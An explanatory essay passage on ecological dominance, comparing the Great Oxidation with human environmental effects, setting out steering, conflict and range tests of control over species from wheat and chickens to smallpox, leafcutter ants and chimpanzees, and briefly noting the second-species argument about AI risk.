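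Researchers still dispute when the change became permanent. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* gives two possible dates, about 2.32 and 2.2 billion years ago, depending on whether later traces of the old sulphur signal came from oxygen-free air or from the erosion of older rocks. The peak oxygen level is known only very roughly. According to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, oxygen overshot to between 1 and 40 per cent of today's level before an apparent collapse.

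### What the oxygen did to other life

Oxygen removed much of the atmosphere's methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and so probably cooled the planet severely. Ice spread close to the equator around the same time, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* cites recent work suggesting that the first oxidation came before the ice, as one would expect if oxygen helped cause the cold.

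Oxygen also damages cells that have no defences against it, and nearly all cells at the time would have had none. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, consider mass mortality a reasonable inference but find scant evidence for a mass extinction of microbes, although popular accounts often describe the event as the first mass extinction. Microbes leave few fossils that specialists can assign to species, so an extinction among them would be hard to detect. An indirect clue comes from microbes living with and without oxygen in a sulphur-rich spring. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports much lower diversity where oxygen reached, and attributes this to oxygen driving out lineages that had once been widespread. But the two habitats may differ in other ways, and the spring contains only what has survived until today.

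In the long run, oxygen made other kinds of life possible. Cells that use oxygen to break down food get several times more energy from it, and nearly all animals depend on oxygen. The Great Oxidation was an enormous effect, though whether it was a disaster or an opportunity depends on the lineage.

Cyanobacteria did all this without cognition. Natural selection favoured cells that could use water, and oxygen accumulated as a by-product. The cells could not represent the atmosphere, had no preference about it, and had no way to change what they were doing if the result had harmed them.

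Plants may have done something similar on a smaller scale. Algeo and Shen argue that the spread of land plants triggered two of the five largest extinctions of the past half-billion years. Roots broke up rock and released nutrients, rivers carried these to the sea, algae bloomed, and the water lost its oxygen. They admit there is no unambiguous evidence that a key new plant group appeared just before either crisis. They still class the spread of land plants and modern human-caused warming together as crises triggered by living things.

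### Land, water and plant growth

The phrase "human-dominated planet" owes much to *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (1997), in which the ecologist Peter Vitousek and three colleagues compiled existing estimates of human effects. By those estimates, people had transformed between a third and a half of the land surface and were using more than half of the accessible surface fresh water. They were also converting more nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use than all natural processes on land combined. Carbon dioxide in the air had risen by nearly 30 per cent since the start of the Industrial Revolution (the increase is now about 50 per cent), and human action had driven about a quarter of bird species to extinction.

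Every item on this list is an effect, whether or not people intended it. Farmers cleared land and made fertiliser on purpose, but the warming caused by burning coal was unintended. Vitousek and colleagues did not need to separate intended and unintended effects to summarise environmental change, but readers who take "domination" to mean mastery are inferring more than the list supports.

Ecologists have since combined many of the effects on land into one measure, the human appropriation of net primary production. Net primary production is the growth that plants add in a year after meeting their own energy needs. To calculate how much of it people appropriate, researchers use a vegetation model to estimate how much would grow without people, then subtract what remains in ecosystems after land use and harvest. For example, a hectare of forest might add ten tons of carbon a year, while the wheat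 field that replaced it adds seven. If farmers harvest five of those seven tons, two remain, so people have appropriated eight.

Krausmann and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, found that the share of potential plant growth on land that humans appropriate rose from 13 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005. The population roughly quadrupled over that period, so appropriation per person fell, mainly because farmers got more from each hectare. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) puts the current share at about 30 per cent. Its baseline is average plant growth before industrialisation rather than potential growth today, so not all of the difference from 25 per cent is a real increase.

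Irrigation can make a desert grow more than it would naturally, and if enough of the extra growth stays on the land, human appropriation of plant growth there is negative. A low figure therefore does not always mean that people have left a place alone. Globally, though, humans appropriate a quarter or more of plant growth on land, a remarkable share for a species with about a ten-thousandth of the world's biomass.

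### Human-made mass and human movement

Elhacham and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated the mass of everything people have made and still use, most of it concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. They added up the materials that entered use each year and subtracted those that people had demolished or thrown away. The total was about 1,100 Gt and was doubling roughly every twenty years. They concluded that human-made mass overtook the dry weight of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years. If the water in living things is included, the date moves to the 2030s.

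The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets what one species has made against the bodies of all the others, leaving out what the others have made, such as coral reefs, limestone formed from shells, and oxygen. The Great Oxidation probably raised oxygen to about 1 per cent of the atmosphere, according to *The hard steps model*. That much oxygen would have weighed more than 50,000 Gt, around fifty times as much as all human-made objects in use.

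Rosenberg and colleagues compared the movement of humans and other animals by multiplying each group's biomass by the distance its members travel in a year. Humans have a biomass of 0.43 Gt and move about 30 kilometres a day, which comes to roughly 4,000 Gt km a year, with a range from 3,400 to 7,000. The total for all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods is about 100 Gt km a year.

Humans move about 600 Gt km a year (mass multiplied by distance) by walking alone, which is probably more than all wild land animals move in total. Cars and motorcycles account for about 65 per cent of human movement, counting the mass of the people but not the vehicles. Humans exceed wild animals only on land, because animals in the sea move about 30,000 Gt km a year. Sea animals moved about 80,000 Gt km in 1850, and most of the decline came from fishing and whaling.

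Movement is an indirect measure of effect. Rosenberg and colleagues note that animals spread nutrients, compact soil and mix water as they travel, but that the researchers' movement figure measures none of these effects directly. For example, a train commuter adds to the human total without dispersing seeds. The loss of animal movement in the ocean is better evidence of dominance by effect because people caused this change in other species.

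### Oxygen and industry compared

The Great Oxidation changed the planet more than people have. People have added about 1,100 Gt of carbon dioxide to the air, a fiftieth of the mass of the oxygen in the example above. The oxygen also changed which ways of living were possible. However, cyanobacteria are a group of thousands of species and have had far longer to act than people have.

Humans are changing the atmosphere much faster than cyanobacteria did. If oxygen reached 1 per cent of the air within a million years, the shortest duration that geologists first proposed for the transition, it would have accumulated at an average of about 0.05 Gt a year. Carbon dioxide is now accumulating at nearly 20 Gt a year, several hundred times faster. Speed matters to other species because a slower change gives populations more time to move or to adapt, which takes many generations.

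Reversibility is less clear-cut. Atmospheric oxygen fell back several times before it became permanent, and has lasted for more than two billion years since. Some human effects would fade within decades or centuries if people stopped causing them. For example, forest often returns to abandoned fields. But part of the added carbon dioxide will stay in the air for many thousands of years, and extinct species will not come back.

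The clearest difference between cyanobacteria and humans is that humans intended some of their effects on the planet, such as farmland and dams. They caused others unintentionally, often without knowing it at first. The size of an effect does not indicate whether it was intended.

### Climate change as an effect without control

In 1992 governments agreed on a treaty that aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. In this case, the human effect on the atmosphere has grown for three decades while governments have failed to control it, despite their formal commitment to limit it.

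People do control many of the individual decisions that produce emissions, and they make them because they prefer cheap energy. A driver who burns petrol gets where she wants to go, and a government that subsidises coal gets electricity. But most people making these decisions would also prefer a stable climate, and what each of them does has almost no influence on whether they get one. They fail to coordinate, though each has a good deal of control over their own affairs. This matters for any claim about what humans can do as a species, because the species does not act on a single set of aims.

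Humans have also brought one of their effects on the planet under control. Refrigerants and spray-can gases damaged the ozone layer. After an international agreement in 1987, manufacturers largely stopped making them, and the layer is slowly recovering. The problem was relatively easy to fix because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available. Cognition clearly made a difference, because chemists had to work out the cause before anyone could remove it. Cyanobacteria supplied the oxygen that formed the layer, but they could not have worked out what was damaging it.

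### The vote on the Anthropocene

Many scientists call the present period of large human effects the Anthropocene. In March 2024 a panel of geologists voted twelve to four, with some members abstaining, against making it a formal epoch, a unit of the geological time scale like the Holocene, which covers the past 11,700 years. Under the proposal, the epoch would have begun in 1952, when fallout from hydrogen bomb tests left plutonium in sediments around the world, and the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario would have been the reference site. Some of the proposal's supporters challenged the voting procedure, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

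The geologists were voting on whether the time scale needed a new unit starting in 1952, not on whether people have greatly changed the planet. The union said the term "Anthropocene" would remain useful for describing human impact. Several opponents thought a 1952 start understated that impact because it left out thousands of years of farming and forest clearance. Some of them had already proposed, in *The Anthropocene as an Event, not an Epoch* (Gibbard and colleagues, 2022), that geologists treat the Anthropocene as an event, as they do the Great Oxidation, for example. An event can begin at different times in different places and needs no fixed boundary.

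## Dominance as control over other species

Although grass covers the North American prairie, people determined what happened to the bison. Hunters reduced the herds from tens of millions to about a thousand animals by 1889. Ranchers and conservationists then bred from the survivors, and there are now several hundred thousand. The bison hardly changed in that time. Their numbers rose because people had begun to want live bison more than hides and cleared land.

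Dominance by control is power of this kind, and three tests help to show how far a species has it:

- Steering: the other species' fate would have been different if the controller had aimed at something different.
- Conflict: the controller gets its way when its interests conflict with the other's.
- Range: the controller can do this for many different aims and with many different species.

Wheat and bacteria do not want anything, so a species' interests here are the survival and reproduction of its members. An individual animal also has an interest in what it tries to get or avoid, and a hen's individual interests can differ from those of chickens as a species.

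All three tests are matters of degree. The cyanobacteria that filled the air with oxygen score close to zero on steering, because nothing they did was directed at the microbes the oxygen harmed.

### Accounts of power between people

Sociologists and philosophers developed most of these ideas to describe relations among humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* gives two classic definitions. Max Weber defined power as a person's chance of getting his way with others even when they resist, which is close to the conflict test. Robert Dahl held that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she otherwise would not. This is closer to steering, but it doesn't require that he wanted the result. A driver who breaks down on a motorway changes what thousands of people do without having much power over them.

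Neither definition includes how much the power covers or how long it lasts. A locksmith has power over someone who has lost her keys on a cold night, but it covers only one door and lasts about an hour.

Power in this sense is a capacity, so it can exist without anyone using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, in the republican tradition of political philosophy, a slaver who leaves enslaved people alone still dominates them because he could interfere whenever he chose. Similarly, a government that protects a forest it could clear has control over the animals that live there. The steering test therefore has to cover aims people might have had, as well as those they do have.

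Many of these philosophers hold that only agents, meaning beings that act on beliefs and desires, can dominate or be dominated. They say weather and disease dominate people only metaphorically. This requirement makes sense for them because their subject is injustice, and nobody can treat wheat unjustly. A comparison between species can drop the requirement for the controlled species. It is harder to settle whether the controller must be an agent, especially in the case of ants.

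The argument about AI uses a version of the conflict test. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk), a wiki page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes humans as dominant because human desires tend to prevail when humans and other animals want the same land. Winning land is weaker than steering, because a species can take another's land and have no further say in what happens to that species.

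### Huxley's criterion of progress

In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), the British biologist Julian Huxley proposed that greater control over the environment and greater independence of it "may provisionally be taken as the criterion of biological progress" (quoted in *Evolution*, a review of the book in American Scientist). Huxley did not assume that humans must be an improvement on earlier forms of life. By his criterion, a mammal that stays warm in winter would be more advanced in that respect than a lizard that cannot, even if humans had never evolved.

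In 1949 the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson compared control over the environment with other possible measures of progress, such as adaptability, structural complexity and the invasion of new habitats. He argued that progress can only be judged by a chosen standard, that different standards favour different lineages, and that evolution as a whole has not followed any one of them. Simpson and Julian Huxley also differed over ethics. Maienschein and Ruse (2010), in *Evolutionary Ethics in the Twentieth Century*, quote a historian who likened Huxley to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who drew moral lessons from evolution, and Simpson to Huxley's grandfather, T. H. Huxley, who thought no such lessons could be drawn.

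Simpson's criticism is a good reason not to call control "progress", but we can still ask which species has the most control. Huxley's criterion is awkward for that purpose because it combines control over the environment with independence from it, and one can increase while the other decreases. A bacterial spore can survive for decades without food or water, so it is very independent of its environment, but it controls nothing. Farming gave people control over many other species but also made them dependent on a few grasses.

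### Whether wheat domesticated people

Some writers have argued that this dependence reverses the usual account of domestication. In the 1980s, the archaeologist David Rindos asked who had domesticated whom, the grass or the human. He answered that one could equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them" (quoted in Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*).

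The journalist Michael Pollan, in *The Way We Live Now*, compares a gardener planting potatoes with a bee visiting a flower. The bee is drawn to symmetry and sweetness and the gardener to size and taste, and the plants that satisfy them spread. Pollan argues that it makes no difference to the potato that the gardener is sometimes aware of his desires. He even describes lawns as something grasses have done to people, since mowing keeps the trees out. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the same argument about wheat, which was a wild grass of the Middle East ten thousand years ago and now covers about 220 million hectares, roughly nine times the area of the United Kingdom.

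Without the metaphor, the claim is that plants with traits that suited people left more descendants, and that people rearranged their lives to grow them. This is true, and people's intentions seem to have mattered little at the start. When wild wheat ripens, the ear shatters and the seeds fall, whereas domesticated wheat holds its grain until someone threshes it. According to Eat This Podcast (2025), tougher ears may have been a nuisance to gatherers who beat wild grain into a basket, because they needed ears that shatter, and people probably developed sickles to cope with the change. Archaeologists had long assumed that early farmers chose the tougher ears.

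Larger grains may not have been intended either. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to competition among seedlings in the environments people had created, and cites an analysis of ancient grains that found no link between larger grains and selection for yield. *Domestication and the evolution of crops* (Alam and Purugganan, 2024) describes early domestication in general as a long process of weak, unconscious selection. People therefore influenced early wheat's traits mostly without intending to, so it does poorly on the steering test.

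Modern wheat is a much better example of control. Tall wheat tends to topple when farmers use a lot of fertiliser, because the ears grow too heavy for the stalks. Breeders in Mexico crossed local wheat with a short-stemmed Japanese type and released their first short varieties in 1962. If they had wanted long straw for thatching, they could have bred for height instead.

Conflicts between people and crops are harder to find, because both usually gain when a crop spreads. Seedless bananas and grapes are one case. People like them, but the plants can no longer reproduce by seed and persist only because growers keep planting cuttings. Scientific American notes that domesticated wheat also needs human help to reproduce. The archaeologist Ian Hodder calls the mutual dependence of people and crops an "entanglement".

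Wheat supplies roughly a fifth of the world's calories, so humanity could not give it up next year, although any one farmer could stop growing it. This dependence limits what people can do with wheat, but it does not mean that wheat controls them, just as a herder who would starve without his goats still decides which of them to kill.

Pollan's comparison with the bee leaves out this ability to change course. The gardener's awareness doesn't change how a potato spreads this spring, but it affects what can happen to potatoes later. People who learn that a variety is prone to blight can abandon it, cross it with a resistant one or store its seed in a freezer. A bee can learn which flowers have the most nectar, but it can't decide to breed a flower for a new purpose.

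Pollan's objection about range is stronger. In *The Botany of Desire* (2001), he argues that people overstate the power domestication gives them, because they have tried and failed to domesticate many plants and animals. Tens of thousands of plant species are edible, but people have domesticated only a few hundred, and 15 of these provide 90 per cent of human calories, according to *Domesticability*. Humans still grow far more kinds of crop than any other farming species does.

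### What farm animals' numbers depend on

Steven Budiansky made a similar case for animals in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). According to *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review of the book in First Things, he argued that some species "chose" domestication, meaning that individuals that lived near people did better than those that stayed away. In his view, even cattle raised for slaughter benefit because their kind survives, and horses would be extinct without domestication. Chickens fit the first part of his argument well. Dry rice farming attracted their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, and according to Lord and colleagues, people took more than 500 years to start eating the birds.

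Domestication has increased the numbers of some animals. The Netherlands, for example, has about one domesticated pig for every person (Aanen 2010, *As you weed, so shall you reap*). But these numbers depend on what people want. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but tractors and trucks took over their work, and by 1960 only about three million remained. Horses had been extremely successful by Budiansky's measure, yet they could not keep their numbers up once people stopped needing them.

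People also change the animals themselves through selective breeding. When Canadian researchers raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks and the 2005 birds about 4.2 kilograms. Breeders had selected meat chickens for fast growth and other lines for laying eggs, though both kinds descend mainly from the same wild species.

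The treatment of male chicks from laying breeds shows that humans prevail when their interests conflict with those of chickens. These chicks will never lay eggs, and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries in most countries kill them soon after they hatch, several billion a year worldwide. The survival of chickens as a species does not help these chicks, or a hen that would rather be out of her cage. People decide which animals breed, where they live and when they die. Budiansky himself accepts that humans are the dominant partner, and therefore holds them responsible for the animals.

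Biologists disagree about whether domestication, by definition, involves control. In *Core questions in domestication research*, Zeder (2015) defines it as a coevolutionary mutualism, in which both species benefit and each changes in response to the other. In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) also calls it a mutualism but specifies that one species controls the other's fitness (roughly, its reproductive success) to gain resources or services. He questions the idea that humans are themselves domesticated. Spengler and colleagues describe an exchange in which another researcher objected that domestication does not require control.

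Lord and colleagues would leave mutualism and control out of the definition of domestication. They call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside environments that people create, whether or not anyone manages it. Between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, they report, and free-living pigs cause about $800 million of damage a year in the United States alone. They also doubt that mutualism is easy to show, because farming brought people poorer teeth, vitamin deficiencies and new diseases such as measles, which probably came from a cattle virus.

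Mutualism and control are compatible, since both species can leave more descendants even if only one controls the relationship. But domestication alone does not show that people control a species. Human control of pigs in a shed easily passes the steering and conflict tests, but feral pigs keep spreading where people are trying to get rid of them.

### Leafcutter ants and their crop

Some ants have farmed fungi in the Americas for about 66 million years. Leafcutters, the most specialised of these ants, carry pieces of fresh leaf into the nest and grow a fungus on them. The fungus produces nutritious swellings that the workers feed to the larvae. The strains that leafcutters grow can't mate with wild relatives and have lost the ability to digest wood, according to Popular Science's *Ants Have Been Farming Fungi Since The Dinosaurs Died Out*.

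The ants depend just as heavily on the fungus, which is the only food their larvae eat. *Chemical warfare between fungus-growing ants and their pathogens* describes how a parasitic mould called *Escovopsis* can destroy the garden, and the colony with it, if it spreads unchecked.

Leafcutter ants adjust their behaviour to keep their fungus healthy. When researchers added a fungicide to bait, foragers brought it in at first, but after the garden suffered they refused that kind of bait for weeks. This is a limited form of steering, because the ants can respond to the state of the crop but can't choose a different goal. No colony has started growing its fungus as building material, or given it up for a season to try another crop. The fungus's swellings and its dependence on the ants evolved through natural selection over millions of years. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the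 evolution of agriculture* describes the ants as having unconsciously domesticated the fungus.

The ants and the fungus have conflicting interests over reproduction. If the fungus grew mushrooms, it could spread its spores outside the nest, but it would use up material that could otherwise feed larvae. It rarely grows them in leafcutter nests, which suits the ants. It is less clear how much of this is due to the ants' behavior and how much to the fungus having evolved to travel with new queens, who carry a piece of it to start their own gardens.

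The fungus also restricts the ants that farm it. Different strains tend to attack each other when they are together, and *Symbiont Interactions in a Tripartite Mutualism* (Poulsen and Currie, 2010) suggests that this may prevent ants from growing more than one strain in a colony. Human farmers can plant incompatible crops in separate fields.

### Argentine ants and a manipulative fungus

The Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*) wins conflicts with other ants without farming or using them. Ships carried it from South America to New Orleans by 1891, and it had reached California by 1907. Its workers are only two to three millimetres long, but where it spreads along the Californian coast, most of the native ants that forage on the ground disappear. Argentine ants find food quickly, bring large numbers of workers to it and raid rival nests. Outside the species' native range, neighbouring colonies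 often don't fight one another, so they can form large cooperating populations. One in southern Europe extends for about 6,000 kilometres, from Italy to north-western Spain.

However, the Argentine ant drives out nearly every native ant it can beat. It can't spare a species because that species might be useful later. It also needs moisture, so native ants survive in drier ground nearby. A survey in New Zealand found that it had disappeared from about 40 per cent of the places where it had once been established, for reasons that remain unclear.

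A parasitic fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* affects a single host much more precisely. In Thai forests, it infects carpenter ants that nest high in the trees. An infected ant comes down from the canopy, bites into the underside of a leaf about 25 centimetres above the ground and dies with its jaws locked. The fungus then grows a stalk from the ant's head and releases spores over the forest floor. When researchers moved dead ants up into the canopy or down to the ground, the fungus failed to reproduce normally.

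The fungus passes the conflict test because the outcome benefits it and kills the ant. It does poorly on range. In a laboratory experiment, a related fungus killed ants of every species that researchers infected, but it changed the behaviour only of species it infects in nature. Whether the fungus is steering depends on what counts as an aim. The place where the ant dies suits the fungus very well, but natural selection produced that match. If conditions on the forest floor changed, the fungus could not make an ant die somewhere else, though its descendants might evolve to do so.

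### Smallpox

Human control over some species is nearly complete, and smallpox is the best example. The virus killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensive campaign against it in 1967, when more than ten million people a year were still catching it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

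Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep live smallpox virus. Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy these stocks, and the virus's continued existence depends almost entirely on what people decide.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, so it had no animal host to return from. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, which let health workers find each patient and vaccinate the people nearby. One dose of vaccine protected for years, and the virus did not evolve resistance to it. Since 1980 people have eradicated only one more disease, the cattle plague rinderpest, in 2011. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, had still not succeeded in 2025.

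### Mosquitoes, rats, bacteria and rabbits

Mosquitoes have survived several attempts to eliminate them. In 1947 governments in the Americas agreed to eliminate *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever and dengue, and by 1962 they had cleared it from 18 countries. Then programmes lapsed and the mosquito returned. In 2024 the region reported about 13 million cases of dengue. The WHO's worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria, launched in 1955, relied heavily on insecticides. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to them, and the WHO abandoned the campaign in 1969. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year.

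People may be able to control mosquitoes better than they have so far. In 2018 researchers introduced a gene drive, a genetic change that an animal passes to nearly all its offspring, into caged populations of a malaria mosquito. The populations died out within about a dozen generations. Because control is a capacity, a method that people had but chose not to use would count towards it. But success in cages is weak evidence that the method would work across a continent, where mosquitoes would have far more chances to evolve resistance.

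People can eradicate rats from islands. Helicopters dropped poisoned bait over the rat-infested parts of South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, between 2011 and 2015, and the project team declared the island free of rats in 2018. Cities have been much less successful, and in a study of 16 cities published in 2025, rat numbers had risen significantly in 11. People can kill almost any rat they find, but that gives them little control over how many rats there are.

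Bacteria adapt even faster. Doctors in Britain began using the antibiotic methicillin around 1960, largely because many staphylococci had become resistant to penicillin. They reported methicillin-resistant staphylococci in 1961. Drug-resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Weeds can respond similarly to farmers. Those that look like the crop escape weeding and leave more seed, so the weeds increasingly resemble it. Spengler and colleagues note that some of these mimics eventually became crops themselves.

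People's failure to steer other species is particularly clear with introduced species, because people often brought them in on purpose. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria, Australia, released about two dozen rabbits to hunt, and within decades rabbits had overrun much of the continent. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. But milder strains soon spread and the rabbits evolved resistance. Australia still has perhaps 200 million rabbits.

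All of these species multiply quickly, and most live close to people or inside them. People can kill huge numbers of them, but each campaign also selects for individuals that can survive it. None of this gives the rats or bacteria control over people. Mosquitoes have a very large effect on people, killing far more of them than lions do, but they don't direct what people do. If people found a cheap way to eliminate mosquitoes, the mosquitoes could respond only by evolving.

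### Who exercises human control

The failures also show how much control over other species depends on people cooperating. In 1958, at the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox, and the United States became one of the campaign's main supporters. When the countries of the Americas began to cooperate less closely against the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, it spread back into countries that had cleared it from those that had not.

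Political philosophers have a similar problem in deciding when a group has power. Some group of people could overpower almost anyone if they acted together, so the mere possibility of such a group can't be enough for domination. One solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only groups that have solved their coordination problems or are about to. By this standard, humanity does not control rats or mosquitoes worldwide, even if eight billion people acting in perfect agreement could. Humanity has rarely acted as one group, and what looks like control by the species is usually control by farmers, companies or governments, sometimes at odds with one another.

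### The cases compared

The last column of the table covers the aims that the controller can pursue in that one relationship.

| Controller and other species | Steering | Conflict | Range of aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and farm livestock | Yes, over breeding, growth and numbers | Yes | Wide: food, wool, work, company |
| People and wheat | Weak at first, strong now | Mostly, though people depend on it | Wide: yield, height, baking quality, disease resistance |
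| People and smallpox | Yes: destroy it or keep it | Yes, since 1977 | Fairly wide: eradication, storage, research |
| People and mosquitoes | Partial | Local wins, often reversed | Mostly suppression |
| People and rats | Good on some islands and in laboratories, weak in cities | Mixed | Suppression, research, pets |
| People and resistant bacteria | Weak during infections | Temporary wins | Mostly suppression |
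| People and rabbits in Australia | Weak | Partial | Mostly suppression |
| Leafcutter ants and their fungus | Towards one fixed goal | Mostly | Narrow: food |
| Argentine ants and native ants | Very little | Yes, where it is moist enough | One outcome: exclusion |
| *Ophiocordyceps* and carpenter ants | Only through evolution | Yes | One outcome: death in a suitable place |
| Wheat and people | No | No | None |

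Humans control a far wider range of species, for more purposes, than any other animal in the table. People manage cattle, yeast, salmon and oak woods for different purposes, and have taken up many of these purposes within a few generations. Each of the other animals controls one species, or a group of similar species, in one way. However, the Argentine ant is more successful in conflicts with native ants than people are in conflicts with rabbits, so winning conflicts reliably does not require a large brain.

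### Whether control needs aims

Steering requires something that functions as an aim. If an inherited tendency were enough, any cause would count, since a different climate would also have changed the fate of the bison. A stricter condition is that the controller must respond to how things are going and correct its behaviour when they go wrong. A thermostat does this without needing to understand anything, and so do leafcutter ants when they stop bringing in leaves that harm their fungus. Cyanobacteria did not regulate the air in this way, and *Ophiocordyceps* probably does very little correcting once it has infected an ant.

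The definition therefore requires a small amount of cognition, or something like it, and the range test requires considerably more. Natural selection can fit a species to one task, but it takes many generations, and a species that controls hundreds of others for changing purposes needs a faster way to find out what works. Popular Science's *Ants perfected farming 30 million years ago in the desert* draws the same contrast when it points out that people, unlike the ants, could notice changes in their crops and select the traits they wanted.

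Research on animal domestication supports this. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes three possible routes to domestication. In the commensal route, one species gets used to living near another and benefits from it. This requires no plan, and the paper presents a case between a fish and an invertebrate. The other two routes begin with hunting a species or with setting out to domesticate it, and they require intentional behaviour that researchers have observed only in humans.

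So it is partly true by definition that a species with wide control over others must be able to learn and to pursue new aims. To that extent, it is neither a discovery about human dominance nor evidence about AI. The definition doesn't specify where the learning takes place. Edward Jenner tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, nearly two centuries before the last case. By the time of that case, the eradication campaign had freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, a cheap forked needle that made each dose go further, and many thousands of health workers, few of whom could have invented the vaccine or the needle. The three tests don't show how much of that success came from individual brainpower and how much from knowledge that people had passed on and improved.

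## Whether more intelligent animals dominate less intelligent ones

If greater intelligence gives a species control over others, the same pattern should appear among nonhuman animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the usual comparison of humans with chimpanzees is a sample of one. Humans control many less intelligent species, but these are not independent cases, because every one also involves whatever else is peculiar to humans, such as speech or hands that are free to carry tools. To separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of these other traits, we need to compare pairs of nonhuman species.

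AI Impacts gives the example of elephants and moths. Elephants are much more intelligent, yet it isn't clear that they have dominated moths in any sense. This is a fair counterexample to a general rule that smarter animals dominate. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that smarter animals win when interests conflict, because elephants and moths rarely want the same thing. An elephant that pushes over a tree may kill every caterpillar on it, but only as a side effect of feeding.

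The LessWrong post has a better example in chimpanzees and leopards, which share forests and have directly opposed interests in whether leopards eat chimpanzees. The writer, who disclaims expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others or is safe from them.

### Chimpanzees and leopards in the field

Researchers have recorded encounters between chimpanzees and leopards from West to East Africa. In some populations, they considered leopards responsible for almost 40 per cent of adult deaths, according to *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter*, citing earlier work. Researchers have to infer some attacks. In August 2009, researchers in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, found a female of about 52 dead with throat wounds while other chimpanzees were giving alarm calls. *Novel Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex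 Isolate from a Wild Chimpanzee* attributes her death to a leopard but notes that her condition had been declining for years.

Chimpanzees at Taï respond to the danger of predation by travelling in smaller parties with a higher proportion of males. Chimpanzees also hunt monkeys, birds and reptiles, sometimes cooperatively, and *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* describes two fatal attacks by groups of chimpanzees in Gabon. Gorillas are much heavier than chimpanzees and also have large brains, so the attackers' numbers probably mattered more than any difference in intelligence.

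The leopard example is therefore valid, since neither species has much control over the other. Chimpanzees adjust their movements to avoid leopards, but they don't control where leopards live or how many there are. Leopards don't determine the fate of chimpanzees either.

Game theory also gives a reason to doubt that the cleverer animal will win a contest. A commenter on the post cites the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals meet over a resource worth V, and each either fights (Hawk) or backs down if the other fights (Dove). A Hawk that loses to another Hawk suffers an injury of severity C. If C is greater than V, neither strategy takes over, and the population settles at a proportion V/C of Hawks. For example, if V is 2 and C is 10, a fifth of the animals are Hawks.

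In such a game, an animal that never backs down can beat one that weighs the risks, because the second does better by yielding. But the risks in the model are fixed, so it does not cover an animal that can change them, for example by throwing a spear from a safe distance.

### Animals released in new places

Biologists have tested larger samples, using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence and survival as the outcome. People have released hundreds of species outside their native ranges, and records show which established lasting populations. If large brains help animals cope with unfamiliar food and predators, large-brained species should have succeeded more often.

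Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, tested whether brain size helps mammals establish themselves in new places, using 66 species. They calculated each species' relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller its brain is than expected for its body weight and taxonomic order. The mammals established themselves in 343 of 446 introductions, and species with relatively large brains succeeded more often, even after allowing for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses. Absolute brain mass made no difference.

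The size of the advantage is uncertain. The model's coefficient for relative brain size was 1.45, with a standard error of 0.64 and a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.2 to 2.7. The whole range is positive, so larger relative brain size fairly clearly goes with better odds, but the effect could be slight or very large. Sol and colleagues note that most introductions were to habitats shaped by people, so the result may partly reflect an ability to live on farms and in towns.

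Their finding replicates earlier work on birds, which covered 645 introductions of 195 species. Later tests are more mixed:

- Among amphibians and reptiles, *Smart Moves* finds that larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food there is too scarce to support an expensive organ.
- Among fish, an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 species found no effect of relative brain size, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. With so few species, it could easily have missed a modest one.
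- Among 40 species of crow and raven, brain size does not predict which have colonised islands, according to a comparison listed in *How to behave when marooned*.

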